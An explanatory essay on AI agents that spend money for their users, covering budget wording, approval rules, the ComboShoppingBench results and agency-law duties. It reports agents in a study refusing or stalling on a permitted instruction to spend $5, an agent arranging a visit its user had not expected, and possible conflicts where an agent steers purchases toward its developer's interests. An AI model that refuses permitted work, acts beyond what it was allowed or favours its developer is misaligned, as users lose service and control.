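# When AI agents should spend more or less than they were asked to

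## Spending authority and what it means to spend well

AI agents are AI systems that take actions toward a goal, and a growing number of them can now spend money. People use them to order shoes and book train tickets, and firms use them to restock shops and to write software using paid computing. Lawyers and economists have long studied arrangements in which one person acts for another, and much of their vocabulary applies to AI agents too. The principal is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends and for whom it acts. Spending authority is the permission to commit that money, with its limits on amount, purpose and seller. For example, a parent sets all three limits by telling an agent to buy a birthday present for under $40 from a particular toy shop.

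An agent overspends when it exceeds its spending authority or buys something worth less to the principal than it costs. It underspends when it forgoes a purchase that the principal had authorised and that would have been worth more to the principal than it cost. Overspending usually appears on a bank statement, while the effects of underspending appear later and elsewhere, such as when a parcel arrives late or a cheap part breaks, and the principal may never connect them with the few dollars the agent saved.

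### Which agents can pay, and when they must ask

The best-known agents that make payments are personal ones. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent with its own secure computer and browser that works across its user's everyday apps. Muse can also fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to a company statement quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*.

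Payment firms connected to Muse, Meta's AI assistant, within weeks. FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026) reported that Stripe's digital wallet, Link, would let Muse pay directly at more than a million businesses and would issue virtual cards for other shops. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) covered a similar deal for PayPal merchants worldwide. Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026) reported that Shopify stores followed, through the Shop Pay checkout.

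Muse can keep comparing sizes and delivery estimates after the user closes the app, but it cannot complete a purchase without the user's approval. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method. One of Link's payment routes enforces this with a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Meta also runs a second agent, Sentinel, which helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user has not approved.

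OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, work under much the same rule. On November 13, 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a Dot pay without access to the user's card details. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), users register a card once, then approve each order by checking the items, the price and the card to be charged, and confirming with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network issues a substitute number for the payment only after this confirmation, and bills the payment to the user's real card. At launch, OpenAI limited Wallet to adults in the United States who subscribe to its Pro plan and hold an eligible US card. Dots are more widely available than Wallet was at launch. On December 2, OpenAI announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Plus subscribers could use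 them worldwide.

The rule that agents must ask before buying is older than Muse or Dots. When OpenAI brought purchases into ChatGPT in September 2025, users had to agree explicitly to each step (Fortune, 2025). Agents can now pay in many more places, but Muse and Dots still normally need approval for each purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set on amount, category or period, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Public opinion may slow that change. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

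Sellers restrict these agents too. Amazon has blocked Muse from its shopping site, and United Airlines announced a policy in November that restricts agents' access to its digital platforms. Other shops turn agents away by accident, because fraud filters built to stop automated checkout can decline a purchase that the cardholder approved. Access also varies between wallets. In July the payments company MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet for users of Claude and ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) listed shopping on Amazon among its uses. An agent can therefore find the best offer only among the shops that admit it, and the user may not realise that a shop that turned the agent away had a better one.

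### Purchases and running costs

A personal agent that needs approval for each purchase can search and propose, but it has hardly any authority to pay. This works for a person who buys a few things a week, but poorly for a shop. An agent that runs a shop has to choose stock, reorder it and set prices, and an owner who had to confirm every box of crisps would save little work by using one. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent in that role needs a balance or purchasing budget that it can spend without asking for approval.

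Coding agents, which write, run and test software, introduce a different kind of spending. Developers of AI models commonly charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, so every file a coding agent reads and every failed repair adds to the bill. The agent may also use rented computers to run its tests, or call on a stronger, more expensive model for a hard step. These are running costs, meaning what the agent's own work costs in tokens, computing and paid tools, as distinct from what it buys for the principal. Renting a server to host the principal's website is a purchase, but renting the same server for an afternoon so that the agent can test its code is a running cost.

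The distinction matters because the controls differ. A purchase passes through a checkout, where a wallet can stop it and show the principal a total. Running costs build up in small amounts as the agent works, so there is no single point at which to ask for approval. Someone other than the principal may also bear them. Muse is free, with optional subscriptions for heavier use, so Meta bears much of the cost of a light user's long search for shoes. A firm that pays for its coding agent by the token bears all of that agent's running costs. One agent can do both kinds of spending. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the wallet as a payment method for agents in Codex, the company's coding product, as well as for Dots, although Dots came first.

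### Allowed, worthwhile, known

Anyone judging an agent's payment has to ask whether the agent was allowed to make it, whether it was worth the money, and whether the principal knew about it. When people shop for themselves, the answer to all three is usually yes, because they have the authority, want the goods and can see what is happening. When an agent buys for them, the answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

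GeekRadar describes an agent that proposes a pair of shoes at the correct price but in the wrong size. Because the total looks plausible, the user might see the order and approve it without noticing the size. The payment would then be allowed, but the shoes would be useless. A cap on the amount would not have caught the mistake because the price was correct.

A permission can also cover an action that the principal does not know about. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) recounts the complaint of Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto. A standing message setting on Facebook Marketplace let Muse arrange for a buyer to collect a keyboard from Robb's building. Robb expected another request for approval before any visit and was away when the buyer arrived. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. Muse committed Robb's time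 and no money, but a standing permission to spend could go wrong in the same way. A limit that a user sets in January could cover a purchase in June that the user no longer expects. Wallet's record of each purchase and Muse's log of its actions and permissions help after the event.

Underspending is hard to detect through either approvals or records. A user who reviews the items, the total and the card sees what the agent proposes to buy, but may not see a better product that the agent passed over. That product won't be on the receipt either. Requiring approval for each purchase therefore guards well against unauthorized payments but does little to catch poor choices made before checkout.

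### A delivery worked through

Suppose a principal asks an agent to send a parcel that has to arrive by Friday. If it is late, the principal loses $200. The agent finds two services.

| Service | Price | Chance of arriving on time | Expected cost of lateness | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $12 | 80% | 20% × $200 = $40 | $52 |
| Express | $30 | 99% | 1% × $200 = $2 | $32 |

The expected cost of lateness is the chance of a late arrival multiplied by the loss it would cause. Express is priced $18 higher than standard, but it is $20 cheaper on average once this cost is added. Sending a hundred parcels by standard would cost $1,200 in fees, and about 20 would be late, for a loss of $4,000. Sending them by express would cost $3,000 in fees, and about one would be late, for a loss of $200.

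The answer depends on the $200 loss. Express adds $18 to the price and lowers the risk of lateness by 19 percentage points, so it is worth buying only if lateness costs more than about $95 ($18 divided by 0.19). If lateness cost $50, the expected total would be $22 for standard and $30.50 for express.

If the principal also sets a cap of $25, the agent must not spend more than that. (A cap differs from a target, which is roughly the amount the principal wants the agent to spend.) Express is still worth $20 more to the principal than standard, but it costs $5 more than the cap, so the agent may not buy it on its own authority. It can buy standard, or it can tell the principal what another $5 would achieve and ask for permission. Calculating that express is worth more does not authorize the agent to exceed the cap. The principal may be short of cash this week, or may know that the client will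 be away until Monday, in which case both the $200 figure and the argument for express are wrong.

The definitions sort the possible outcomes as follows:

- With no cap on the price, an agent that picks standard underspends. It saves $18 and leaves the principal $20 worse off on average.
- With the $25 cap, an agent that buys express without asking overspends, even though the purchase is good value and the parcel will very probably arrive on time.
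- With the $25 cap, an agent that buys standard does not underspend, because the principal had not authorised the price of express. If it never mentions express, though, the principal has no chance to raise the cap.
- With no cap and a loss from lateness of only $50, an agent that buys express overspends by $8.50, entirely within its authority.

The agent's running costs also count toward the total. Choosing the right service saves this principal $20. If the agent spends $25 on tokens and paid lookups before choosing express, the total comes to $57, which is $5 more than if it had bought standard immediately.

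### Why price is easier to read than value

The prices are the only numbers in the delivery example that an agent can count on finding. The seller displays an exact price in dollars before the purchase. The reliability of a service is an estimate, often the seller's own. The cost of a late delivery isn't on the courier's website because it depends on the principal's plans, which the principal may not have mentioned or even worked out.

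An agent with no figure for the cost of lateness still has to act as if it had one. If it compares only prices, it treats lateness as free and always chooses standard, which can mean underspending. If it treats every deadline as critical, it always chooses express and overspends on parcels that nobody is waiting for. Both errors come from the same missing information, and the dividing line between them is that $95, which the agent cannot work out from the prices.

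Missing facts about quality can mislead an agent in a similar way, because it may take a high price as a sign of good service when that is only sometimes true. Express is the better buy only if it arrives on time more than 89% of the time. If the advertised 99% is really 85%, the expected total cost of express rises to $60, and the agent has paid $18 more for an option that leaves the principal worse off.

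Results do little to correct either habit. Four standard parcels in five arrive on time, and each of those looks like $18 saved. Someone who checked only the agent's receipts would count the late fifth parcel as a saving too, because the $200 loss isn't on the courier's bill. Savings are also easy to advertise. OpenAI's examples of what a Dot can do include looking for a better deal after an internet bill goes up, and spotting that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. A refund of that $300 is a clear gain, but a cheaper internet contract is a gain only if the connection is as good, which the user can't tell from the monthly bill.

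The principal's own time is the hardest of these costs for an agent to judge, because it doesn't appear on any invoice. If a principal values an hour at $60, an agent that saves $3 on postage by choosing a collection point 20 minutes away has used $20 worth of the principal's time. Paying $15 for a courier to spare the same person a five-minute walk is also a poor trade, since it saves only $5 worth of time. Approval requests take a little of the principal's attention too, and if the proposed shoes are the wrong size, the principal also has to edit the basket.

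## How to read a budget: limits, targets, ranges and silence

The $25 cap in the delivery example set the most the agent could pay, but not how much of the $25 the principal wanted it to spend. By contrast, "around $25" gives the agent an amount to aim for, and "between $20 and $30" rules out the cheapest services as well as the most expensive ones. The agent has to know which kind of instruction it has received to judge whether a low bill is a success or a failure.

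### Five common instructions

The table applies five instructions to the purchase of an office chair.

| Instruction | What the agent may spend | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| "No more than $300" | Any amount up to $300 | It passes over a better chair under $300 that was worth the extra money |
| "Around $300" | Close to $300, and slightly more if necessary | It buys a clearly worse chair than $300 normally buys |
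| "Between $250 and $350" | Any amount in the range | It pays less than $250 without asking |
| "Use up the $300 grant" | All of it, on things the grant covers, before the deadline | It leaves money unspent that could have bought something useful |
| No figure | The normal price of a chair that suits the purpose | It buys the cheapest chair, which doesn't suit the purpose |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has ruled on phrases like these for decades. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) gives the example of a department that receives $1 million for construction, with $100,000 of it set aside for renovating offices. If Congress writes "not to exceed" $100,000, the department may spend less on renovation and use the rest for other construction. "Not less than" $100,000 means the department can't move any of that sum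 to other construction. Some phrases have no settled meaning. GAO has treated "shall be available only" as a maximum in one decision and a minimum in another, depending on what Congress intended.

Although shoppers don't word their budgets the way Congress does, a cap from either creates no duty to spend, so a principal who wants a minimum has to state one.

A bare figure is harder to interpret. In appropriations law, "for renovation of office space, $100,000" sets a maximum, but in conversation people often use round numbers loosely. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and three AI models from 2024 interpreted statements about prices. People were slightly more likely to take a precise number such as $51 as exact than a round one such as $50, whereas the models were much more likely to take the round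 number as exact. If an agent can't tell whether "$300" is a cap or a target, treating it as a cap is safer because it avoids spending money the principal never authorised. The agent can still use the figure as a clue to the quality the principal expects.

An agent also has to read a cap together with the goal. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes a request for one piece of furniture in each of several categories, with the highest total rating possible for $1,000. The paper reports that an agent that clicked through web pages chose items one by one until it exceeded the budget, then stopped with some categories empty, although cheaper items would have fitted the budget. An agent that could retrieve prices and ratings as structured data wrote a program to compare the combinations and returned the best one under $1,000. Because the user had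 asked for the highest rating, leaving money unspent would have made the result worse if that money could have raised the rating.

*On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2020) compares "around 30" and "between 20 and 40" as answers to how many people will attend a lecture. "Between" sets fixed limits and doesn't favour any number inside them, while "around" has no sharp limits and suggests that the speaker thinks numbers near 30 are more likely than numbers further away. If budgets work the same way, $255 and $300 fit "between $250 and $350" equally well, but $300 fits "around $300" better than $255 does.

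The instruction to use up a grant comes closest to a duty to spend. US federal departments have a similar duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* describes one law that bars departments from spending more than Congress provided and another that limits the government's power to withhold the money, so the same sum can be both a maximum and a minimum. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the government may delay spending for a few reasons, including savings from greater efficiency, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. Officials still may not waste the money. GAO wrote in a decision on emergency-management funds that they must "prudently obligate" it, meaning commit it with care, while it remains available. An agent with $2,000 of a research grant left in the final month should likewise look for equipment that the project can use and the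 grant covers. If there is none, it should tell the principal early enough before the deadline to ask the funder for an extension.

An agent can also leave money unspent for reasons unrelated to how it reads a budget. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, a paper for a humorous computer science conference, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave 11 agents the details of a prepaid card holding $5 and told them to do whatever they wanted with the money, but to "please spend it". Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate to charity. Those that refused cited card security, safety rules and having no use for purchases, rather than thrift. One agent advised the researchers to freeze the card, and another concluded that someone had stolen it. These agents doubted whether they should use the card at all, so a clearer budget would probably not have helped.

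The donations show what an agent may do when it has money but no stated purpose. One agent could see stored information about the account holder, a security researcher, and gave the $5 to a digital rights group because this suited his field. The same agent without that information chose a medical charity. Each version was tried only once. A principal's history is also a natural guide when an instruction gives no amount. Someone who asks an agent to send flowers to their mother has authorised an ordinary bouquet, and past orders can show what is ordinary for them. The legal test is similarly how a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand the request.

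### How agents handled the wording in ComboShoppingBench

*ComboShoppingBench*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, tests whether agents can follow caps, targets and ranges. Its 291 tasks each ask for several items that have to work together, such as a phone with compatible accessories or a meal for a group. Of these, 151 involve ordinary online products, 90 involve takeout or rapid local delivery, and 50 combine the two. Agents search a fixed copy of a catalogue with more than 4 million products, and receive five or six coupons per task, some of which they can't combine.

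The budget applies to the final payment, which is the price of the goods minus discounts plus delivery. In one of the paper's examples, the goods cost CNY 150. One coupon takes off CNY 20 and a second takes 10% off the remaining CNY 130. With CNY 5 for delivery, the final payment is CNY 122.

The researchers built each task backwards from a solution. An AI model first found a suitable basket, and a program calculated its lowest final payment after coupons. The program then set a band reaching 15% above and below that payment, or CNY 5 if that was more, and rounded the edges outward. For a basket costing CNY 298.14, the band before rounding runs from CNY 253.42 to CNY 342.86, and rounding widens it to 250 to 350. The request for this basket could take three forms:

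- a cap of CNY 350
- a budget of "around CNY 300"
- a range of CNY 250 to CNY 350

A pseudorandom procedure gave 100 tasks a budget cap, 88 a target and 103 a range. Agents never saw the original basket and didn't have to match it, and a third of the fully successful answers shared no product with it.

The 15% came from a questionnaire. Li and colleagues showed 35 people shopping requests with target amounts and asked for the lowest and highest final payments they would still consider "about" the stated amount. The median answers were 17% below and 13% above, or CNY 249 to CNY 339 for a target of CNY 300.

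The benchmark covered 11 AI models, each with extended reasoning on and off. To succeed, an agent had to choose suitable goods, use the best legal coupons, stay within the budget, present the plan clearly and report the costs accurately. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, succeeded on 61.2% of tasks. With reasoning off, the same model succeeded on 14.4%, and the share of tasks on which it found the best coupons fell from 94.2% to 39.2%.

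How often agents met a budget depended heavily on its wording. Across all configurations, 85% of answers met caps and 87% met ranges, but only 49% met "around N" budgets. Another 36% of answers to "around N" requests fell below the accepted band, so at most 15% went above it. Li and colleagues suggest that agents often treat "around N" as an upper limit.

The comparison with ranges supports this. The band was set the same way for both wordings, and the pseudorandom assignment makes it unlikely that the "around N" tasks were much harder. Agents usually respected a minimum when the request stated one, so they could find baskets at the right price. If they had aimed for N and missed because they couldn't see the edges of the band, more of the errors should have been above the band.

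Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, though. The cap and range requests refer to the final payment, while the target request refers only to "the budget". An agent might reasonably have chosen goods listed at CNY 300 and then applied CNY 60 of coupons, bringing the final payment to CNY 240, below the band. Every request also asked for the coupons that saved the most money. The researchers intended the agent to choose a basket within the band first and then minimise its price, but some agents may have also tried to save when choosing the goods.

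### Does "around N" indicate a level of quality?

Li and colleagues justify the lower limit by arguing that a much cheaper basket implies a different product tier, a smaller quantity or a less complete set. This is plausible because a principal who wanted only a limit could have written "up to 300", and giving a price is much easier than listing every quality they want in a set of kitchen knives. A shop assistant who hears "around 300" would not usually bring out a set that costs 80.

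But a product tier depends on the quality of the goods, and the benchmark checks the price paid. If an agent finds knives of the same quality for CNY 230, the principal gets the intended tier and keeps CNY 70. Most people would welcome that, but the benchmark would mark it as a failure. The same goes for the goods listed at CNY 300 and discounted to CNY 240, since the coupon doesn't change their quality.

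The questionnaire can't resolve this because it asked what "about" means, not what people want to pay. Someone can deny that 200 is "about 300" and still be happy to pay 200. Respondents also disagreed about the meaning. The median gap allowed below the target was 17%, but half of them allowed that much or more, so some would presumably accept CNY 240 as "about 300".

"Around" can also express a guess. Égré and colleagues write mainly about speakers who don't know the exact number, and a principal may say "around 300" only because they think knives cost that much. If so, they would welcome a lower price, and the agent can infer little from it about the quality they want. In the benchmark, no principal meant either, because a program calculated the budgets from the hidden baskets.

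The suitability scores also don't show whether the cheap baskets were worse. An AI judge, told to ignore the budget, checked the goods against the needs stated in the request. If the request were only for a phone case that fits, a flimsy case for CNY 15 would pass as easily as a sturdy one for CNY 90. Counting how many cheap baskets passed would show whether they met the stated needs, but not whether they met unstated expectations about quality.

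A direct test would use people who had set their own budgets. Researchers could show each person a basket for CNY 230 and another for CNY 300, first without prices and then with them. People who found the baskets equally good would probably prefer the cheaper one. If someone still preferred the CNY 300 basket after seeing the prices, an agent that bought the cheaper one for them would have underspent.

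Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense for an agent to recheck the goods when the total is unusually low. It can compare materials, sizes, warranties and sellers with what N normally buys. If the cheaper items are as good, it can buy them and mention the saving. If it can't tell, it should show the principal both options. This takes little extra effort for agents like Muse and Dots, which normally have to ask before buying.

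### Five hard cases

Suppose a principal asks an agent to buy a colleague a gift for around $50. If a $50 teapot is on sale for $35, the agent can buy it, because the colleague receives the same gift. A teapot that normally sells for $35 is a different gift, and the principal may worry that it looks cheap. If the colleague has a wish list, the agent can look for the best price on an item from it. In a gift exchange where everyone has agreed to spend $50, the participants may care about the amount itself, so the agent should ask before spending much less, even on a bargain.

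A $50 restaurant with excellent reviews falls short of an instruction to book a **dinner for clients** at $80 to $120 per person, because the host may want a setting that shows the clients they matter. If the range came from the company's expenses policy, $120 is still a limit, but $80 may only be what such dinners usually cost, so the $50 restaurant could be acceptable. If the clients' employer doesn't let them accept meals worth more than $75, the agent should tell the principal and propose somewhere cheaper.

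A cheaper medicine is often just as good. Suppose a principal asks for their usual allergy tablets for about $20, and a generic with the same active ingredient, dose and number of tablets costs $6. The $20 is probably just what they paid last time, so the agent can buy the generic unless the prescriber has ruled out substitution or the principal has reacted to one of its other ingredients. The agent would fall short if it chose a weaker dose or a delivery that arrived after the current packet ran out. If it is unsure whether two medicines are interchangeable, it should refer the question to a pharmacist, because the saving is small compared with the possible harm.

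An advertising budget of $100 a day can be a target or something closer to a limit, depending on the strategy. Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* describes a setting that is designed to spend the whole average daily budget on getting as many conversions, such as sales or sign-ups, as possible. Another setting aims for a chosen average cost per conversion instead. Because the $100 is a daily average, spending can exceed it on some days. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, most campaigns with this budget can cost up to $200 on a single day (twice the average) but no more than $3,040 in a month (30.4 times the average).

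Spending the full budget isn't always worthwhile. Suppose an agent has $100 to advertise a shop that makes $25 from each new customer before advertising costs. The first $60 brings in six customers and the remaining $40 brings in one. The average cost is about $14 per customer, which looks profitable, but the last customer cost $40 and brought in only $25. An agent with no other instructions should stop at $60 and explain why. If the principal is launching a product and wants as many early customers as possible, spending the full $100 may be right. A stated maximum cost per customer would be a reason to spend less.

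Someone who says "whatever it takes" may be exaggerating, not granting unlimited authority. When Tsvilodub and colleagues gave three models statements such as that an electric kettle cost $10,000, the models tended to take the figures more literally than people did. The models had roughly accurate information about kettle prices, so the difficulty was in working out what the speaker meant. Two of the three interpreted the statements more like people did after the researchers gave them an example of reasoning through the speaker's likely intentions and typical prices.

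Suppose a traveller tells an agent to get them home tonight for a parent's operation, whatever it takes. The agent can reasonably choose a $900 flight over a $200 bus that might arrive too late, but it shouldn't pay $2,400 for a flight that lands at the same time as the $900 one. If only the $2,400 flight would arrive in time, the choice depends on the traveller's circumstances. Someone who has approved similar fares before probably means "whatever it takes" fairly literally. If the fare would empty their account, the agent should ask before buying, and hold the seat in the meantime if the airline allows it.

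## What the law expects of people who spend other people's money

A human assistant who booked the traveller's flight home would also have to decide what "whatever it takes" allowed. Courts have ruled on many choices like this. In its Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, sums up the rules that US courts apply. The Institute adopted the third edition in 2005 and published it in 2006, according to Georgetown Law Library's *Restatement of the Law*. Courts often rely on the Restatement of Agency, though it isn't a statute.

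### The duties of a human agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the agent) agrees to act on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. Under section 2.02, the agent may do what the principal has asked for, expressly or by implication, and anything necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent who drives a package across the country and can buy fuel at the principal's expense without asking.

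Incidental authority can extend further than a principal expects. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a 2018 case about homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed shingles. The federal appeals court cited section 2.02 and held the homeowners to the arbitration terms on the packaging, although only the roofers had handled it. Buying shingles usually involves accepting the maker's terms. But Open Casebook also describes a tax and estate lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court in that case found that the lawyer had no authority to sign. Estate planning has little to do with hospital admission.

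Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within the authority given, which rules out spending too much. It also requires the agent to obey the principal's lawful instructions, which rules out holding back money that the principal has ordered the agent to spend.

The agent must also be loyal (section 8.01). That includes taking no benefit from third parties, such as a secret commission from a supplier, and not using the principal's property for anyone else's purposes. Section 8.08 adds a duty to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances. State laws on powers of attorney, which let one person manage another's affairs, contain similar rules. Under Florida's statute, a court must take an agent's special expertise into account if the principal relied on it. The agent is liable for a fall in the value of the principal's property only if the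 agent breached a duty, so a sensible purchase that turns out badly doesn't make the agent liable.

The agent also has two duties to keep the principal informed. Section 8.12 requires the agent to account for money received and paid out. The Arkansas courts applied the same duty to an employee who ran a store and kept no proper record of its receipts and payments. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the agent's work. This second duty is more useful against underspending, which rarely shows up in accounts.

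Trustees, who manage property for someone else's benefit, have a separate rule about costs. Section 7 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, allows a trustee to incur only costs that are appropriate and reasonable in relation to the assets, the purposes of the trust and the trustee's skills. The trustee doesn't have to choose the cheapest service. Paying $2,000 for a valuation makes sense before selling a $600,000 house, but not before selling a $1,500 piano. An AI agent's running costs should likewise be in proportion to the value of its task.

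A trustee generally follows the terms of the trust rather than a principal's daily instructions, and so has more independence than an agent. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes an agent as an extension of the principal, and some others who owe a duty of loyalty as substitutes who decide what is in the beneficiary's best interests. DeMott, as the Restatement's reporter, was responsible for drafting it.

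### Four decisions for a café

Suppose a café owner has an assistant who may spend up to $400 on a piece of equipment and $200 on a food order.

| Situation | What the duties call for |
|---|---|
| A $430 coffee grinder should last twice as long as the best one under $400 | Ask before buying |
| The owner orders $600 of printed flyers, and the assistant thinks they are a waste of money | Warn the owner, then comply |
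| The freezer fails overnight with $3,000 of food inside, a repair costs $350, and the owner can't be reached | Pay for the repair and report it immediately |
| A suitable mixer costs $280 | Buy it and leave the other $120 unspent |

The better grinder is probably worth another $30, but the assistant can't treat the extra cost as incidental to the purchase. Incidental authority covers only what an instruction leaves open, and the owner has stated a cap. As with express delivery and the $25 cap, the assistant should tell the owner about it. If the café needs a grinder before the owner can answer, the assistant should buy the best one within the cap.

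If the assistant buys the $430 grinder anyway, the café may still have to pay for it. Under section 2.03, an agent has "apparent authority" when a seller reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may make the purchase. A supplier that has filled the assistant's orders for years without hearing of any cap could reasonably believe this. The cap would then matter only between the owner and the assistant.

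The assistant should explain the concern about the flyers, perhaps by pointing out that last year's brought in only four customers. If the owner still wants them, the assistant has to order all of them. Ordering half, or waiting until the offer on the flyers has expired, would disobey the owner. The owner doesn't have to justify a lawful purchase and may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about, such as a promise to the printer.

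This duty doesn't require the assistant to follow an unlawful order, and the assistant can give up the task by telling the owner. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the flyers advertise a concert and the band cancels, the assistant should hold the order and tell the owner.

The freezer case is different because the owner never considered repairs when setting the limits. Section 47 of the second Restatement, from 1958, allows an agent to do what seems reasonably necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in the agent's charge. It applies only if the situation was unforeseen, the agent's instructions don't cover it, and contacting the principal is impracticable. Section 2.02 of the current edition supports a similar conclusion because it bases authority on what the agent reasonably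 understands when acting.

An agent can be liable for acting without first trying to contact the principal. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), an English railway company had to pay damages for selling a trader's tomatoes locally when they were spoiling after delays, because it could have asked the trader for instructions first. The café assistant should therefore call the owner and anyone the owner has named as a deputy, and see whether a neighbour has room in a freezer. If none of this works, paying $350 to save $3,000 of food is reasonable, but buying a $4,000 freezer isn't. If the owner has said never to exceed the limits even in an emergency, the assistant must let the food spoil. A sale on grinders that ends at midnight isn't an emergency, since the owner would miss a bargain but lose nothing in the assistant's care.

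An AI agent should be at least as strict about emergencies as the law is. It can usually message its principal in seconds, and a fraudster could falsely report a broken freezer to get it to pay for a repair.

The money left over from the mixer belongs to the owner, so the assistant can't keep it or spend it on unrequested attachments. DeMott discusses a similar dispute, in which customers sued the travel site Priceline after bidding for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could supply the room for less, then kept the difference as well as its stated fee, without telling the customers. An agent who did this without the principal's consent would breach the duty of loyalty. But a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2013 because the customers hadn't shown that Priceline was their agent. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its product an "agent" doesn't necessarily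 owe its users an agent's duties.

The mixer also has to be good enough for the café. If the café bakes bread every morning and the mixer can't handle bread dough, an assistant who didn't check its capacity has probably breached the duty of care. When the principal has set only a cap, this duty is the closest agency law comes to a rule against underspending. It requires the assistant to make the checks a competent buyer would make, but not to spend close to $400.

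### Approving a purchase afterwards

A principal can approve an unauthorised purchase after the agent has made it. This approval, called ratification, gives the purchase the same legal effect as if the agent had been authorised from the start. The café owner could ratify the purchase of the $430 grinder by telling the assistant to keep it, or by using it for a month after reading the invoice.

Under the Restatement, the owner isn't bound by a ratification made without knowing the important facts, such as the price. The owner also can't ratify only part of the purchase by keeping the grinder and refusing to pay the last $30. Ratification can come too late, for example after the seller has withdrawn.

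Later approval doesn't always protect the agent, either. If the owner accepts the grinder only because the seller would otherwise sue and the loss would be larger, the owner may still have a claim against the assistant. An agent therefore shouldn't exceed a cap in the hope of approval later. It also shouldn't assume that silence means approval, since a user who never opened a notification about a purchase hasn't knowingly approved it. Even when a user does approve a purchase, that doesn't raise the cap for the next one.

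### Should AI agents follow these rules?

As a matter of law, AI agents aren't agents at all. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary, and the Restatement's definition covers only persons. The argument for applying these duties to AI agents is therefore about how they should behave, whatever their legal status:

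1. A principal who delegates spending can't foresee every choice or watch every payment.
2. The agent can therefore harm the principal by exceeding its authority, choosing carelessly, favouring someone else or hiding what it did.
3. The duties of human agents reduce these risks by guiding how agents interpret instructions, when they obey and what they report.
4. AI agents that spend money pose the same risks.
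5. The duties would reduce those risks for AI agents too, because they mostly describe conduct that an AI system can carry out.
6. AI agents should therefore follow them, unless the principal agrees to something else or a better rule is available.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Human agents who break the rules can lose their jobs or have to pay damages. An AI agent has no assets, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that existing US law can't hold it responsible. If the duties work only because agents fear the consequences, they won't work for software.

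But a duty can guide someone who would never face a lawsuit. Under section 3.05, almost any person can act as an agent, and the agent's legal capacity affects only what that agent personally owes. A parent can send a ten-year-old to buy milk on the family's account at the corner shop. The child still shouldn't use the account to buy sweets, although nobody would sue over it. Developers can likewise train and test AI systems against a standard of conduct. The objection does show that someone other than the AI system needs a reason to do that training and testing, but this matters more for deciding who should pay for an agent's mistakes than for deciding how the agent should behave.

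Divided loyalty is a harder problem, because an AI agent works for its user but its developer trains it and may profit from what it buys. Human agents often have employers with their own interests too, and the law doesn't forbid every overlap of interests. For example, under the Maine Legislature's *Agent's duties*, an agent with power of attorney who acts carefully and solely in the principal's interest isn't liable just because the agent also benefits.

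Section 8.06 requires the principal's consent where a conflict would breach the duty of loyalty. The agent must first disclose the important facts, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that could reasonably be expected. DeMott adds that agreeing to a relationship doesn't mean agreeing to everything the other party may do in it. A vague sentence in the terms of service would therefore be a poor excuse for an agent that steers users towards shops that pay its developer.

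In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) notes that OpenAI took no cut of Wallet transactions at launch, but warns that merchant fees or advertising could create a conflict of interest that users can't see. Running costs create a conflict even without merchant payments. A developer that charges by the token earns more from a long search, while one that charges a flat subscription saves money if the search ends early. Loyalty is probably the duty AI agents are least able to guarantee, because the user can't inspect how the developer trained them.

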